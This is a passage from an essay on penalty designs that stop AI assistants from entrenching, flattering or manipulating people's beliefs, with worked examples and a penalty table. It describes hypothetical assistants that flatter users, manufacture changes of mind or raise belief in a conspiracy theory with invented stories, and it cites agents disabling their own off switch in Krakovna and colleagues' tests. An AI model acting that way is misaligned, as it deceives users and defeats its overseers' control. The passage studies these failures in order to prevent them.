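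Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar problem with random events. Suppose someone who walks into a room knocks over a vase one time in ten. The agent shouldn't prevent this, and it shouldn't break the vase the other nine times. A penalty based on the average rate of breakage can't enforce both rules, so they want to compare each outcome with what would have happened that time without the agent. A simulation can provide this comparison by running the same random events with and without the agent, but they say it is unclear how to make it outside a simulation. For beliefs, it would mean knowing which people would have changed their minds without the agent.

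An evaluator can at least look for signs of manufactured switching. If people in the control group mostly switch after reading strong evidence against their view, while the assistant's users switch at the same overall rate but regardless of what they have read, the evaluator shouldn't be reassured that turnover is equal in the two groups.

### Charging only for change that did not happen

A one-sided penalty avoids some of these problems. The version here is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on people. Let $b_{\text{nat}}$ be the credence a person would naturally have reached and $b$ the credence they actually reached. If their credence would naturally have fallen, the penalty is

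$$\max(0,\ b - b_{\text{nat}})$$

and if it would have risen, the two terms swap places. The system pays when someone falls short of their natural change, but not when they go beyond it. In the running example, the agreeing assistant pays 0.215 and the flattering one 0.315. The flattering assistant pays for all the missing change plus the 0.10 by which it moved the person the other way. The silent, persuading and tutoring assistants pay nothing.

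The penalty therefore isolates entrenchment and no longer punishes the tutor. Because the lesson incurs no penalty, the tutor has no reason to undo it. Staying silent always scores 0, so the penalty creates no incentive to interfere either.

However, the persuading assistant also receives no penalty, even if it misled the person or left out half the evidence. The relative reachability measure has a similar gap, because it penalises losses of reachable states but not gains. When Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their own off switch, the agents did so under the inaction baseline if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted changes in both directions. The researchers note that penalising both directions can also keep an agent from making desirable changes.

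Used by itself, the one-sided penalty can favor an assistant that promotes a conspiracy theory over one that counters it. Suppose that, for the man watching videos about the hospital, belief in the theory starts at 0.20 and would naturally rise to 0.415. An assistant that keeps his belief at 0.20 with accurate figures receives a penalty of 0.215, while one that quickly raises it to 0.90 with invented stories receives none.

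The penalty therefore needs a second term for how the assistant influences people. For example, outside judges could list the main arguments on each side beforehand and weight them by strength. The slant would be the difference between the share of the weighted arguments the assistant raised for one side and the share it raised for the other. Without the weights, the term would reward an assistant for giving a weak case as much space as a strong one. The table adds half the slant to the one-sided penalty, using invented figures for slant.

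| Assistant | Missing change | Slant | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 0.215 | 0.4 | 0.415 |
| Flattering | 0.315 | 0.6 | 0.615 |
| Silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuading | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Tutoring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slant term has to be calculated from the replies because teaching and manipulation can leave a person with the same final credence. The term also helps with the hospital example. If the invented stories had a slant of 0.8, the assistant that told them would get a penalty of 0.40, compared with 0.215 for the accurate one. But the accurate assistant would still get a larger penalty than a silent one. Avoiding that would require an exemption for keeping people's beliefs in line with the evidence, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

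The one-sided penalty also requires knowing which way each person would have moved. A penalty based on a group's average would miss the assistant that kept a hundred people at 0.50. Designers could instead penalise any shortfall in turnover, but that would bring back the incentive to manufacture changes of mind.

Overestimating natural change does more harm than underestimating it. If the designers of the assistants in the running example think the person's credence would have ended at 0.70 instead of 0.585, the agreeing assistant's penalty for missing change falls from 0.215 to 0.10, and the silent assistant still receives no penalty. If they think it would have ended at 0.50, the silent assistant receives a penalty of 0.085 for missing a change that wouldn't have happened, and can avoid it only by pushing the person's credence down. Designers who are unsure should therefore use a low estimate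 of natural change, which lets some entrenchment go unpenalised but doesn't reward the system for changing people's minds.
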